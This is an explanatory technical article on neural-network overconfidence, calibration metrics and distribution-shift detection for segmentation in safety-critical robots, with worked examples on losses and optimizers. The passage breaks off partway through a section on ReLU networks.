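# Neural network miscalibration and the detection of distribution shift in safety-critical robotics

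## What a segmentation network reports and how its confidence is checked

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, person or sky, to every pixel of an image. Self-driving cars and other mobile robots use it to tell a route planner which ground the vehicle may cross and which things it must not hit. A neural network does the labelling after training on images that people have labelled by hand. With each label, it also outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. This number looks like the probability that the label is right, and robot builders often treat a low value as a warning of error. Whether it can serve as a warning depends on two separate properties, which are how closely the average confidence matches the share of pixels labelled correctly and how reliably wrong pixels get lower confidence than correct ones.

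A delivery robot whose network learned from paved city streets might label asphalt as road with a confidence of 0.98, then turn onto a strip of wet clay a minute later and label that as road, also at 0.98. The planner receives the same class and confidence both times, so no rule based only on those two values can stop the robot on the clay and let it drive on the asphalt. *Learning Distributional Uncertainty Estimation for Semantic Segmentation* (Williams, 2024), an Oxford doctoral thesis on driving robots, treats this as the main safety problem, because a confident error can't be distinguished from a confident correct answer without the true labels. An error at low confidence is much less troublesome because the robot can react to it. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) suggests that a car should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its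 network can't confidently tell whether an obstacle lies ahead. This works only if confidence drops when the network is more likely to be wrong.

### From pixel to confidence

The network receives an image as a grid of pixels, each with separate values for red, green and blue. It condenses the grid into a coarser map of features, then expands that map until it has one raw score, called a logit, per class for every pixel. A logit can be any real number. A pixel's logits depend on the rest of the image as well as the pixel's own colour.

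Suppose the network knows three classes, and the logits for a pixel of the clay are 6.0 for road, 2.0 for pavement and 0.5 for grass. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit z and divides by the sum over all classes:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The resulting probabilities are about 0.978 for road, 0.018 for pavement and 0.004 for grass. The network outputs the most probable class, road, and the probability of that class is its confidence. Papers often call this confidence the maximum softmax probability.

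The confidence depends only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 5 from all three gives logits of 1.0, −3.0 and −4.5, but the confidence is still 0.98. The probabilities must also sum to one over the listed classes, which do not include "none of these". A confidence of 0.98 therefore means that the logit for road is much higher than those for pavement and grass, though the clay may not look much like any road in the training images.

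### Calibration

A network is calibrated when its stated confidence agrees with the share of its predictions that are correct. Of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. Guo and colleagues write the condition for perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1,

where Y is the true class, Ŷ the predicted class and P̂ the confidence. The probability on the left runs over a whole population of inputs and their labels, and this is easy to overlook. Calibration belongs to a network together with a set of conditions. A network with excellent calibration on sunny streets in one city carries no guarantee for fog or for the next city. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a paper on object detectors in new surroundings, reports that calibration often breaks there, towards too much confidence or too little, and by amounts that can differ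 between classes, object sizes and parts of the image.

A network is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy. Modern networks tend to be overconfident, largely because of how engineers train them. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) considers overconfidence worse than underconfidence because it gives a false sense of security, while underconfidence is only misleading. The same network can be overconfident in one range of confidence values and underconfident in another.

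A single prediction is either right or wrong, so a confidence of 0.8 cannot be checked on one pixel. The usual procedure is to sort predictions on labelled test images into bins by confidence (0.0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), then compute the mean confidence and the accuracy in each bin. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. The points lie on the diagonal if the network is calibrated, and points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap between confidence and accuracy in one bin may come from only a few pixels.

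The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It averages the gaps between accuracy and confidence and weights each bin by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, and n is the total. Imagine 100,000 test pixels that fall into two bins. In the upper bin are 80,000 pixels with a mean confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.97. The lower bin has 20,000 pixels, with a mean confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.60. Then

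ECE = 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.008 + 0.020 = 0.028.

Stated confidence and accuracy differ by only 2.8 percentage points on average, but the upper bin still contains 2,400 wrong pixels, all with confidence near 0.98. Packed together, they would fill a square 49 pixels wide, enough to cover a pedestrian some way down the street, though they would hardly matter if they were scattered along the edges of buildings. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues point to the maximum calibration error, which is the gap in the worst bin (0.10 in the example). This measure would also miss the square, because the square is in the bin with the smaller gap.

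Averages inside a bin can hide more than that. Suppose 78,000 of the 80,000 confident pixels show road, sky and buildings, and 99% of them are correct. The remaining 2,000 show people, and only 19% of those are correct. The accuracy of the bin is still 0.97. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, catalogues 82 ways to measure calibration and lists seven weaknesses of ECE. Several matter for anyone who compares published figures:

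- With fixed bins, the binned figure is a lower bound on the true miscalibration.
- Bins with few predictions give noisy estimates.
- For a network whose calibration stays the same, ECE falls as the test set grows, so figures from test sets of different sizes do not compare directly.
- Standard ECE covers only the winning class. A planner that cares whether "person" came second with a probability of 0.3 learns nothing from it.

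The number of bins is also a matter of judgement. Using too few averages away differences, while using too many leaves some empty, and Valdenegro-Toro says that no best value exists. Segmentation provides more data to fill the bins, since even a modest test set contains millions of pixels, but neighbouring pixels mostly show the same thing, so they amount to far fewer independent observations.

### Changed conditions and unknown objects

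Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it receives in use. Robots face two forms of it, which need different remedies.

Road is still road in fog, at night or in another country, though it looks different. This is an example of covariate shift, which *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) defines as a change in the distribution of inputs while the rule that links inputs to labels stays fixed. The appearance of an object that belongs to none of the trained classes is usually called semantic shift. *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation* (Zhao, Zang and colleagues, 2026) gives street examples of both. Covariate shift can come from changes in lighting, weather or geographic region, and semantic shift from a barrier, traffic cone or railway that may be missing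 from the class list.

A good enough network can label a listed object correctly in fog, but no network can correctly label an object that is missing from its class list. If the list has no entry for a cone, the network will label the cone as road, pavement, person or something else, however accurate it is on the listed classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network trained only to classify cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. The network cannot give the right answer, and it may well be confident in its wrong one. The builder can address this by extending the class list or adding a way to reject pixels that fit none of the classes.

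The border between the two forms depends on how people define the classes. Williams compares an ordinary city street with a photograph from the New Forest in rural southern England, where a vehicle can also drive on ground beside the paving, and asks which regions count as road. "Road" could mean a kind of surface, anything a vehicle can cross, or whatever the local traffic rules say it is. If it means drivable ground and the clay in the opening example will bear the robot, the label is correct and only the appearance is new. If it means a paved surface, the label is wrong and the clay belongs to none of the classes. The robot's error rate is meaningful only after someone has chosen a definition.

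Segmentation datasets usually have a "void" label for pixels that fit no listed class or that annotators found ambiguous. Standard scoring skips these pixels, although a robot must still deal with them. Published accuracy therefore tends to leave out the pixels where unknown objects would appear.

Terms vary between authors. Valdenegro-Toro uses "feature shift" for both new classes and new appearances and gives "covariate shift" as another name for it, so either term may or may not cover unknown objects, depending on the paper.

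### Three tasks that share one number

The same confidence value can serve three separate tasks, so papers sometimes treat success at one as success at another. Calibration concerns the average level of confidence. Misclassification detection means ranking wrong predictions below correct ones by confidence. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an image or a pixel is unlike the training data.

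The worked example shows that good calibration does not guarantee good ranking, or the reverse. Of its 100,000 pixels, 89.6% are correct. Replacing every confidence with 0.896 lowers the ECE to zero, but confidence then no longer distinguishes wrong pixels from correct ones. Halving every original confidence raises the ECE from 0.028 to 0.434 but keeps the pixels in the same order, so a threshold at half its old value separates correct from wrong pixels just as well as before. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found this second pattern in language models, with high ECE alongside strong separation of right answers from wrong ones.

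Ranking is measured separately, usually by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For misclassification detection, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct pixel has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1.0 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance level. If all the pixels in the upper bin of the example have a confidence of exactly 0.98 and all those in the lower bin exactly 0.70, the AUROC is about 0.82. If every pixel has the constant confidence 0.896 instead, the AUROC is 0.5.

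An OOD detector scores how unfamiliar an input is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Its AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, regardless of whether the network labels either correctly. A network may correctly label an unfamiliar stretch of foggy road and mislabel a blurred kerb in a familiar street. Low confidence on the kerb reflects doubt about which listed class applies, which Li, Lu and colleagues insist is different from doubt about whether the input resembles the training data. Detectors that treat the two as the same make errors as a result.

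A better OOD detector is not always a better error detector. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) compared two small image classifiers of the same design, trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. One had ordinary training, and the other used CutMix, which pastes patches of one training picture into another. CutMix made the classifier better at spotting images from outside the collection, but made its confidence scores worse at ranking the classifier's mistakes. This is only one pair of networks, and the outside images were handwritten digits, which are easy to detect. They propose using two scores, each with its own threshold, so that the system accepts a prediction only if the input looks familiar and the label looks reliable.

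Which task matters most for a robot is debatable. Williams chooses misclassification detection, arguing that safety depends more on whether the robot has mislabeled a region than on whether the region is unusual. Williams also considers calibration too coarse for robotics, because a robot acts on each image as it arrives and a batch average does not protect against one bad frame. These arguments seem right but incomplete. A correct label in untested conditions is partly luck, and a builder may want to know about those conditions even when the labels are correct.

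### Reading the scores

AUROC summarizes a detector's performance over every possible threshold, including many that no robot would use. FPR95 is the false-alarm rate, the share of everything else wrongly flagged, when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the target class. The two can give quite different impressions of the same detector. In *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning*, a detector of changed appearance trained on one variant of the ImageNet photo collection reached an AUROC of 0.81 on another, but its FPR95 was 78%.

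Papers also differ on which class they treat as positive, which changes what a false positive means. Williams treats accurate pixels as positive, so a false positive is a wrong pixel that the system accepts as certain, which is the dangerous case. Valdenegro-Toro treats unfamiliar inputs as positive, so a false positive is a needless alarm. Swapping the classes leaves AUROC unchanged if the score is also reversed, but it generally changes FPR95.

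Neither measure depends on how rare the unfamiliar pixels are, which makes test sets easier to compare but can mislead a robot builder. In an image of two million pixels, almost all familiar, a false-alarm rate of 10% means about 200,000 false alarms, however small the real unknown object is. Williams also warns that a system can score well on error detection by declaring nearly every pixel uncertain. The thesis therefore also reports the share of all pixels that are both accepted and correct. In the worked example, this share is 77.6% at a threshold of 0.9.

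Mean intersection over union (mIoU) is a separate measure of segmentation quality that does not use the network's confidence. For each class, the intersection over union is the number of pixels that both the network and the human annotator assign to that class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. The mIoU is the mean of this ratio over all classes. Plain accuracy can be high even when the network misses a whole class, but mIoU penalizes this failure. If people fill 1% of the pixels and the rest are background, a network that never outputs "person" is 99% accurate, but its mIoU is just under 0.5.

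### The operational design domain

Robot builders describe the limits of safe use as an operational design domain (ODD). Williams defines it as the operating conditions under which engineers have designed a robot to work safely and have shown by test that it does. Standard J3016 from the engineering body SAE International, as quoted by the transport consultancy ACT Research, defines it more loosely as the "specific conditions" under which a driving automation system "is designed to function", with no mention of proof. The stricter definition is more useful here. An ODD can be narrow, as with automated valet parking, which the European Commission defines as a parking feature that works within an ODD. ISO's standard *Road Vehicles* (2023) sets out how to specify an ODD for automated driving.

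For a robot that uses a neural network for vision, the builder collects training images in the conditions the ODD covers and tests the robot in those conditions. Outdoors, the weather changes, the sun comes out or a council replaces the street furniture, and the robot can leave its ODD partway through a journey. The builder can widen the ODD with more labelled data, but labelling is slow. Annotating and checking one image of Cityscapes, a widely used dataset of street scenes, took about an hour and a half, or 7,500 hours for its 5,000 images. Williams pursues the alternative, a system that can detect when it has left its ODD.

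However, an ODD and a training set do not cover the same situations. People define an ODD by conditions such as road type, rainfall and time of day, and a mattress on a dry motorway at noon violates none of them. A monitor that checks the weather and the map would detect no violation, but the network would still have no correct label for the mattress.

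## Why training produces overconfidence

Many networks are overconfident even on test images from the same source as their training images. Much of the cause is the loss, the formula that scores a network's outputs during training. The usual loss still rewards higher confidence after the network labels every training image correctly.

### What cross-entropy rewards

Training adjusts a network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its outputs, in small steps that lower the loss on the training images. For classification the usual loss is cross-entropy. If the network gives the correct class y a probability p_y, the loss is

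L = −ln p_y.

The loss is 0.69 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.5, 0.02 when it gives 0.98, and zero only when it gives 1. Training a segmentation network lowers the average loss over all labelled pixels. The labels are "one-hot", meaning that they assign probability 1 to the correct class and 0 to all the others, however clear the pixel is.

A softmax with finite logits never outputs exactly 1, so the optimizer (the procedure that changes the weights) can always reduce the loss further. The classification error reaches zero once the correct class has the largest logit for every training example. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, trace much of the miscalibration of large networks to training that continues to reduce the loss after the classification error has reached zero.

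The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit shows what the optimizer does there:

∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − yₖ,

where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Suppose the clay pixel with logits 6.0, 2.0 and 0.5 appeared in the training set with the label "road". The derivative is −0.022 for road, +0.018 for pavement and +0.004 for grass. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it raises the logit for road and lowers the other two, although the label is already right. Enlarging the weights of the last layer does this for all correct pixels at once. If they double, the clay pixel's logits become 12, 4 and 1. The predicted class stays the same at every pixel in every image, but the confidence on the clay goes from 0.978 to 0.9996 and the loss falls from 0.022 to 0.0004.

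In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) analysed the simplest case, a linear classifier whose training data a flat boundary can separate perfectly. Gradient descent increases the weights indefinitely, which inflates the classifier's confidence, while the direction of the weights slowly approaches the one that gives the widest gap between the classes. The boundary can therefore still be improving long after the training error has reached zero, even while the loss on held-out data rises. This gives engineers a good reason to keep training even as confidence inflates.

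The choice of loss can greatly change the size of the logits. Cacioli (2026), in *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing*, trained a small image classifier ten times with cross-entropy and ten times with squared error, which does not reward logits larger than the one-hot target. The average length of the logit vector was 11.5 with cross-entropy and 0.78 with squared error, although accuracy was similar (78.5% and 79.0%). The classifier was a predictive-coding network, an unusual design that reaches its outputs through repeated internal corrections, so the roughly 15-fold difference may not carry over to a network for street scenes.

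### A two-class example

Imagine a network with two classes that labels 90% of its test images correctly. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose every prediction has the same margin m, the amount by which the winning logit exceeds the other. The confidence is then 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). A correct prediction costs ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and a wrong one costs ln(1 + eᵐ), which equals m + ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Averaged over nine correct predictions for each wrong one, the test loss is

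ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + 0.1m.

As the margin grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second rises without limit. If the network labels every training image correctly and with the same margin, the training loss has only the first term.

| Margin m | Confidence | Training loss | Test loss | Test accuracy | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.327 | 90% | 0.019 |
| ln 9 ≈ 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 90% | 0 |
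| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.418 | 90% | 0.082 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.800 | 90% | 0.100 |

The test loss is lowest at m = ln 9, where confidence equals accuracy, so with unlimited data, minimizing cross-entropy would lead to a calibrated network. But the optimizer works on the training images, where the network makes no mistakes and a margin of 8 gives a lower loss than a margin of 2.2. Increasing the margin doesn't change accuracy, so an engineer who monitors only accuracy won't notice the overconfidence.

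The example concerns the average level of confidence. With two classes, multiplying all logits by the same positive number doesn't change how predictions rank by confidence, so confidence separates correct from wrong predictions as well as before. With more classes, the ranking can change, though not necessarily for the worse. In Cacioli's experiment, the gap between the two highest probabilities separated correct from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.842 after cross-entropy training and 0.836 after squared-error training. Dividing the cross-entropy logits by about 15 lowered the AUROC to 0.789, so the large logits helped the ranking here.

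Mukhoti and colleagues observed this process in a ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, which they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained it for 350 epochs, or passes through the training images, and cut the size of the training steps tenfold after epoch 150. From then on, the average test loss rose. Misclassified images accounted for the entire rise, since the loss on correctly classified images kept falling. The ECE also rose. Softmax outputs became more peaked for both correct and incorrect predictions, so the network assigned steadily higher confidence to its wrong answers.

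### Size and regularization in 2017

Guo and colleagues made miscalibration a popular research topic by comparing a five-layer LeNet, a 1998 design, with a 110-layer ResNet, both trained on CIFAR-100. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy. This surprised them because a 2005 study by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks.

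They then varied the ingredients of a modern network separately:

- **Depth and width.** Adding layers to a ResNet, or adding filters to each layer, reduced its errors and raised its ECE substantially. Even the smallest versions had some miscalibration.
- **Batch normalization.** This technique rescales the signals inside a network during training and makes very deep networks practical. It worsened the calibration of a six-layer network while slightly improving its accuracy, whatever the other training settings.
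- **Weight decay.** This is a penalty on large weights, which engineers had largely stopped using by then. Calibration improved with more of it, well past the amount that gave the best accuracy.

Most of this fits the mechanism. A bigger network classifies all its training examples correctly sooner and has more capacity to reduce the loss afterwards, and weight decay directly counteracts weight growth. Batch normalization is harder to explain this way, and Guo and colleagues could not say exactly how it affects the final predictions.

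The clearest evidence in "On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" is a single training run of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. Reducing the training step size at epoch 250 immediately lowered both test error and test loss. For the rest of that stage, test loss rose again while test error fell from 29% to 27%. The network was overfitting its probabilities while still getting better at choosing classes, so anyone who picks the version with the fewest errors will pick an overconfident one. Stopping earlier is a poor remedy, because when Mukhoti and colleagues chose the stopping point for best calibration under cross-entropy, test error was significantly higher.

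Guo and colleagues rightly wrote that they could not claim causality. Changing a network's depth also changes its accuracy and how quickly it fits the training set, and they tested the effect of size on only one type of network and one dataset. Many later papers nevertheless presented the results as a trend in which each more accurate generation of networks would be worse calibrated.

### Newer architectures

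The trend did not last. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families on the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset and altered versions of it. Two of the newest families, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were among the best calibrated, and both were more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. Neither relies on convolutions, the small local filters that LeNet and ResNet slide across an image. The Vision Transformer cuts an image into patches and relates every patch to every other, while MLP-Mixer mixes information between patches by simpler means.

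Within most families, the larger models had fewer errors but a slightly higher ECE on ordinary ImageNet pictures. For one pair of Vision Transformers, the error fell from 19.4% in the smaller model to 11.8% in the larger, while the ECE rose from 0.010 to 0.017. On ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise and other digital damage at five levels of severity, the relation between size and calibration reversed for most families, because the larger models' calibration deteriorated more slowly as the damage increased. The reversal was especially clear after the researchers used temperature scaling to correct each model's average confidence on undamaged pictures.

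The two sets of findings are compatible because they compare different things. Guo and colleagues made one kind of network bigger and kept everything else the same. Minderer and colleagues found that size had a similar but much weaker effect within most model families, and that the differences between families were larger than this effect. A family from 2021 differs from a 2017 ResNet in architecture, training data and training schedule, any of which could outweigh the effect of size. The reversal on damaged images is also consistent with these findings, because a larger model that keeps more of its accuracy on blurred pictures has less room to become overconfident.

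It is less clear why the families differ. Minderer and colleagues tested whether the cause was pretraining, which means first training a network on a large general collection of images. They pretrained BiT, a family of ResNets, on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the smallest model's ECE was nearly the same with each dataset (0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185). They concluded that architecture was a major determinant of calibration.

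However, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, trained both types from scratch on ImageNet and got the opposite ranking. A ResNet-50 had an ECE of 3.4%, and two small Vision Transformers had 9.1% and 9.7%. Tan and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains the disagreement, which is plausible because the BiT test covered only ResNets and cannot show how a transformer behaves without pretraining. But they also used different optimizers for the two types, so their comparison does not isolate architecture either. The evidence better supports a claim about whole training recipes than one about transformers.

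Small differences in ECE also call for caution. For the BiT models, Minderer and colleagues could make the relation between accuracy and calibration error positive or negative by changing the number of bins. They also compared more accurate models with better calibrated ones in a simulated task where the system could decline to answer for a fixed penalty. The more accurate model had the lower overall penalty at all practical rates of declining. A robot's penalty for declining is rarely fixed, because stopping is far more dangerous on a motorway than on a pavement.

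A still newer generation of models is underconfident instead. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports this on ImageNet for all three recent designs it examined, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but worse calibrated (an ECE of 0.094 against 0.038). On ImageNet-V2, a new test set collected in the same way as the original, the ECE of the new models fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older ones rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

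The improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because distribution shift generally raises confidence relative to accuracy, which moves an underconfident model towards calibration. Minderer and colleagues had seen the same pattern in the EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family and judged that such models are simply biased in a way that suits a high level of shift. Calibration rankings from ImageNet also do not hold on all data. On four medical image datasets, Hekler and colleagues found convolutional networks consistently better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation. A robot builder therefore cannot infer a network's calibration from its size, its age or its score on web photographs. All of these models also assign one label to a whole image, so the calibration of a segmentation network needs to be measured separately.

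### Overconfidence in a small model

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that a model can be overconfident without memorizing its training data. The usual explanation for overconfidence, as Lane notes, is that networks are large enough to memorize this data. The paper studies logistic regression, which multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds the results into one logit z and turns it into a probability with the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the softmax for two classes.

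Logistic regression can be overconfident even when the model has the right form and too few weights to memorize the training data. In one analysis, the inputs follow a normal distribution, the labels come from a logistic model with true weight vector w*, and the number of examples n is much larger than the number of weights d. When n and d grow large together with d/n fixed at a small value, the fitted classifier is overconfident at every confidence level between 0.5 and 1. The excess confidence is roughly proportional to d/n, so 10 times as much data cuts it to about a tenth.

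The reason is that the fitted weights ŵ are only an estimate. They point in a slightly wrong direction, at an angle θ to the true ones, and they tend to be too long. For all inputs to which the classifier gives probability p, the true probability is the average of

σ( (‖w*‖/‖ŵ‖) · cos θ · σ⁻¹(p) + sin θ · ‖w*‖ · Z )

over a standard normal variable Z. Take p = 0.9, which corresponds to a logit of 2.2. Suppose the true weights have length 2, the fitted ones are about 5% longer, and cos θ is 0.95. The first term shrinks the logit to 1.98, which gives a probability of 0.88. The second term adds random error that the classifier cannot detect. Because the sigmoid flattens out at the top, errors downwards cost more than errors upwards gain, and the average drops to about 0.86. The classifier reports 0.90 and is right 86% of the time.

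The theorem covers only logistic regression without regularization such as weight decay, which would usually reduce the effect. In the textbook case, where the number of weights is fixed and only the amount of data grows, the model is about equally likely to be overconfident or underconfident. Bai and colleagues also constructed a classifier that uses another function in place of the sigmoid and is underconfident at some confidence levels. The rate d/n can't be applied to a deep network by counting its weights. But the result suggests that a smaller network can still be overconfident when the training data are limited.

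### Label smoothing and focal loss

If one-hot labels and cross-entropy reward ever larger logits, one remedy is to change the labels and another is to change the loss.

Label smoothing changes the labels. With K classes and a small constant α, it replaces each one-hot value yₖ by

(1 − α)yₖ + α/K.

In the three-class network of the clay example, α = 0.1 turns the label "road" into 0.933 for road and 0.033 for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the network outputs these probabilities, which happens when the logit for road exceeds each of the other two by ln 28, or about 3.3. The clay pixel's gaps of 4.0 and 5.5 are already larger than this, so training would lower its road logit.

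Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, tested how label smoothing affects calibration. Smoothing with α = 0.05 lowered the ECE of a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 from 0.150 to 0.024, and α = 0.1 lowered that of a larger network on ImageNet from 0.071 to 0.035.

The weakness of smoothing is that α does not depend on how often the network is right. In the two-class example above, α = 0.2 would set the target confidence to the correct 0.9, but α = 0.1 would set it to 0.95. An α that suits clear weather may be too small for fog. Minderer and colleagues trained copies of one network with different amounts of smoothing, tested them on ImageNet-C, and found that the best amount depended on how badly the images were corrupted. After they rescaled each copy's confidence using uncorrupted images, the copy trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity. They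 argue that smoothing only lowers average confidence, and recommend training without it and correcting the confidence afterwards.

Smoothing also removes information, because it draws training images of one class into a tight cluster at equal distances from all other classes. Müller and colleagues illustrated this with two breeds of poodle and a fish, the tench. With one-hot labels, the network's internal features still reflected how much a given poodle picture resembled a tench, but smoothing almost erased this information. They showed the practical effect through distillation, in which a small "student" network learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with smoothing made fewer errors than one trained without it (0.59% against 0.67%), but its student made more (0.91% against 0.74%). The same loss of information could hurt a detector of unfamiliar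 inputs that uses the logits, although they did not test this.

Focal loss keeps the one-hot labels and changes the formula to

L = −(1 − p)^γ · ln p,

where p is the probability of the correct class and γ is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. Researchers first designed it for object detection. The extra factor makes the loss nearly vanish for examples that the network already gets right with high confidence. Mukhoti and colleagues show that each weight update is the cross-entropy update multiplied by

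g(p, γ) = (1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ−1) · ln p.

With γ = 2, the multiplier is about 1.15 at p = 0.2, 0.60 at p = 0.5, 0.03 at p = 0.9 and 0.001 at p = 0.98. A badly misjudged pixel produces a slightly larger gradient than under cross-entropy, and the clay pixel produces one about a thousandth as large. Larger logits still lower the loss, but too weakly to matter much in an ordinary training run.

The effect can also be explained through entropy, which measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes. Mukhoti and colleagues prove that focal loss is at least as large as the mismatch between label and output minus γ times the entropy of the output. Lowering the loss therefore tends to keep some probability on the other classes. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, test loss stayed low late in training for the networks trained with focal loss but climbed for the one trained with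 cross-entropy. Between epochs 150 and 250, as the cross-entropy network became miscalibrated, its last-layer weights grew larger than those of the other networks. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, Tan and colleagues measured an ECE of 2.4% with cross-entropy and 1.2% with focal loss, at nearly the same accuracy.

But focal loss can overshoot and make a network underconfident. Suppose there are two classes, and 90% of the images that look a certain way belong to the first. A calibrated network should assign that class a probability of 0.9, which is where cross-entropy is lowest. With γ = 2, focal loss is lowest at about 0.69. Focal loss improves calibration in practice because it lowers confidence that fitting the training set has raised, but the two effects need not cancel.

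### The effect of the optimizer

Two networks with the same architecture, data and loss can differ in calibration if they are trained with different optimizers, because the optimizers lead to different weights. Recent work has focused on sharpness, or how steeply the loss rises when the weights change slightly.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is an optimizer designed to avoid sharp solutions. At each step it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Tan and colleagues prove, under assumptions they checked in experiments, that the network with the shifted weights gives the correct labels a lower probability than the original network does. From this they derive a bound that suggests SAM increases the entropy of predictions much as focal loss does, mostly late in training.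 On ImageNet, SAM lowered the ECE of their ResNet-50 from 3.4% to 1.5% and of their better Vision Transformer from 9.7% to 1.8%. The transformer's accuracy also rose by four points, so part of its improvement in ECE came from higher accuracy. SAM makes training slower because each step needs a second gradient computation.

Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, tested whether flat solutions are calibrated and sharp ones are not by tracking ECE and sharpness throughout training, mainly in a small network on CIFAR-10. On the training images, the two rose together, peaked at about the same time and then fell together. They explain this using the margin m, the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit. Once a network with K classes gets every training label right, its ECE on those images must lie between Q/K and (K − 1)Q, where Q is the average of e⁻ᵐ. Q also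 sets an upper bound on sharpness, provided that small changes in the weights cannot change the logits too much.

A low ECE on the training images does not assure a robot builder that the network will be well calibrated on new images, as the two-class example shows. The network classifies every training image correctly, so a margin of 2 leaves it underconfident, with an ECE of 0.12. Raising the margin to 8 lowers the ECE to 0.0003. On the test images, some of which the network misclassifies, the same change raises the ECE from 0.02 to 0.10.

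In the study, the correlation between test ECE and sharpness over the course of training depended on the optimizer. It was 0.97 with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and 0.15 with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. It was −0.10 with Muon, a newer optimizer that evens out the size of its updates in different directions. Muon produced unusually large training margins, and its training ECE dropped to almost zero while its test ECE stayed high.

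In another experiment with a 20-layer ResNet, the test ECE was 0.081 for SGD, 0.061 for AdamW, 0.065 for Muon and 0.020 for SAM. Muon's ECE was thus between those of AdamW and SGD, and SAM's lower ECE partly reflects its higher accuracy (85%, against 75% to 81% for the others). Morosini and colleagues then added two penalties to the loss, one for predictions that change with slight alterations to the image and one for margins that vary steeply with the input. Muon's test ECE fell to 0.019 with no loss of accuracy, which supports their view that its large margins were fragile.

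Hedges (2025), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration*, tried to limit logit growth more directly by removing from each update the part that points along the current weights, so that the optimizer cannot lower the loss just by scaling them up. Over 20 training runs of a ResNet-18 on a tenth of CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed at 75% and the largest logit fell from 13.6 to 13.0 on average. The ECE fell from 0.168 to 0.161, which could be due to chance. The effect was stronger in five runs of a wider network, where the largest logit fell from 12.1 to 8.7 and the ECE from 0.14 to 0.12.

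Weight growth alone does not explain these results. In the ResNet-18 runs, the final weights had the same norm with and without the method. Even with the method, the networks' average confidence was 0.91, although a quarter of their answers were wrong.

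## Confidence far from the training data

Cross-entropy training inflates confidence on images like those in the training set. The architecture of many networks also produces high confidence on inputs very unlike the training images. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that almost any network built from ReLU units becomes certain of some class once its input is far enough from the training data. It is hard to judge how much this result explains a network's confidence on a robot's camera images.

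### The theorem for ReLU networks

A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Most other parts of a convolutional network, such as convolutions and residual connections, are linear. While no unit switches on or off, the whole network is therefore an affine function, which multiplies the input by a matrix and adds a constant. The switching points divide the space of possible inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions. In region l the logits are

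f(x) = Vˡx + aˡ,

where the matrix Vˡ has one row per class.

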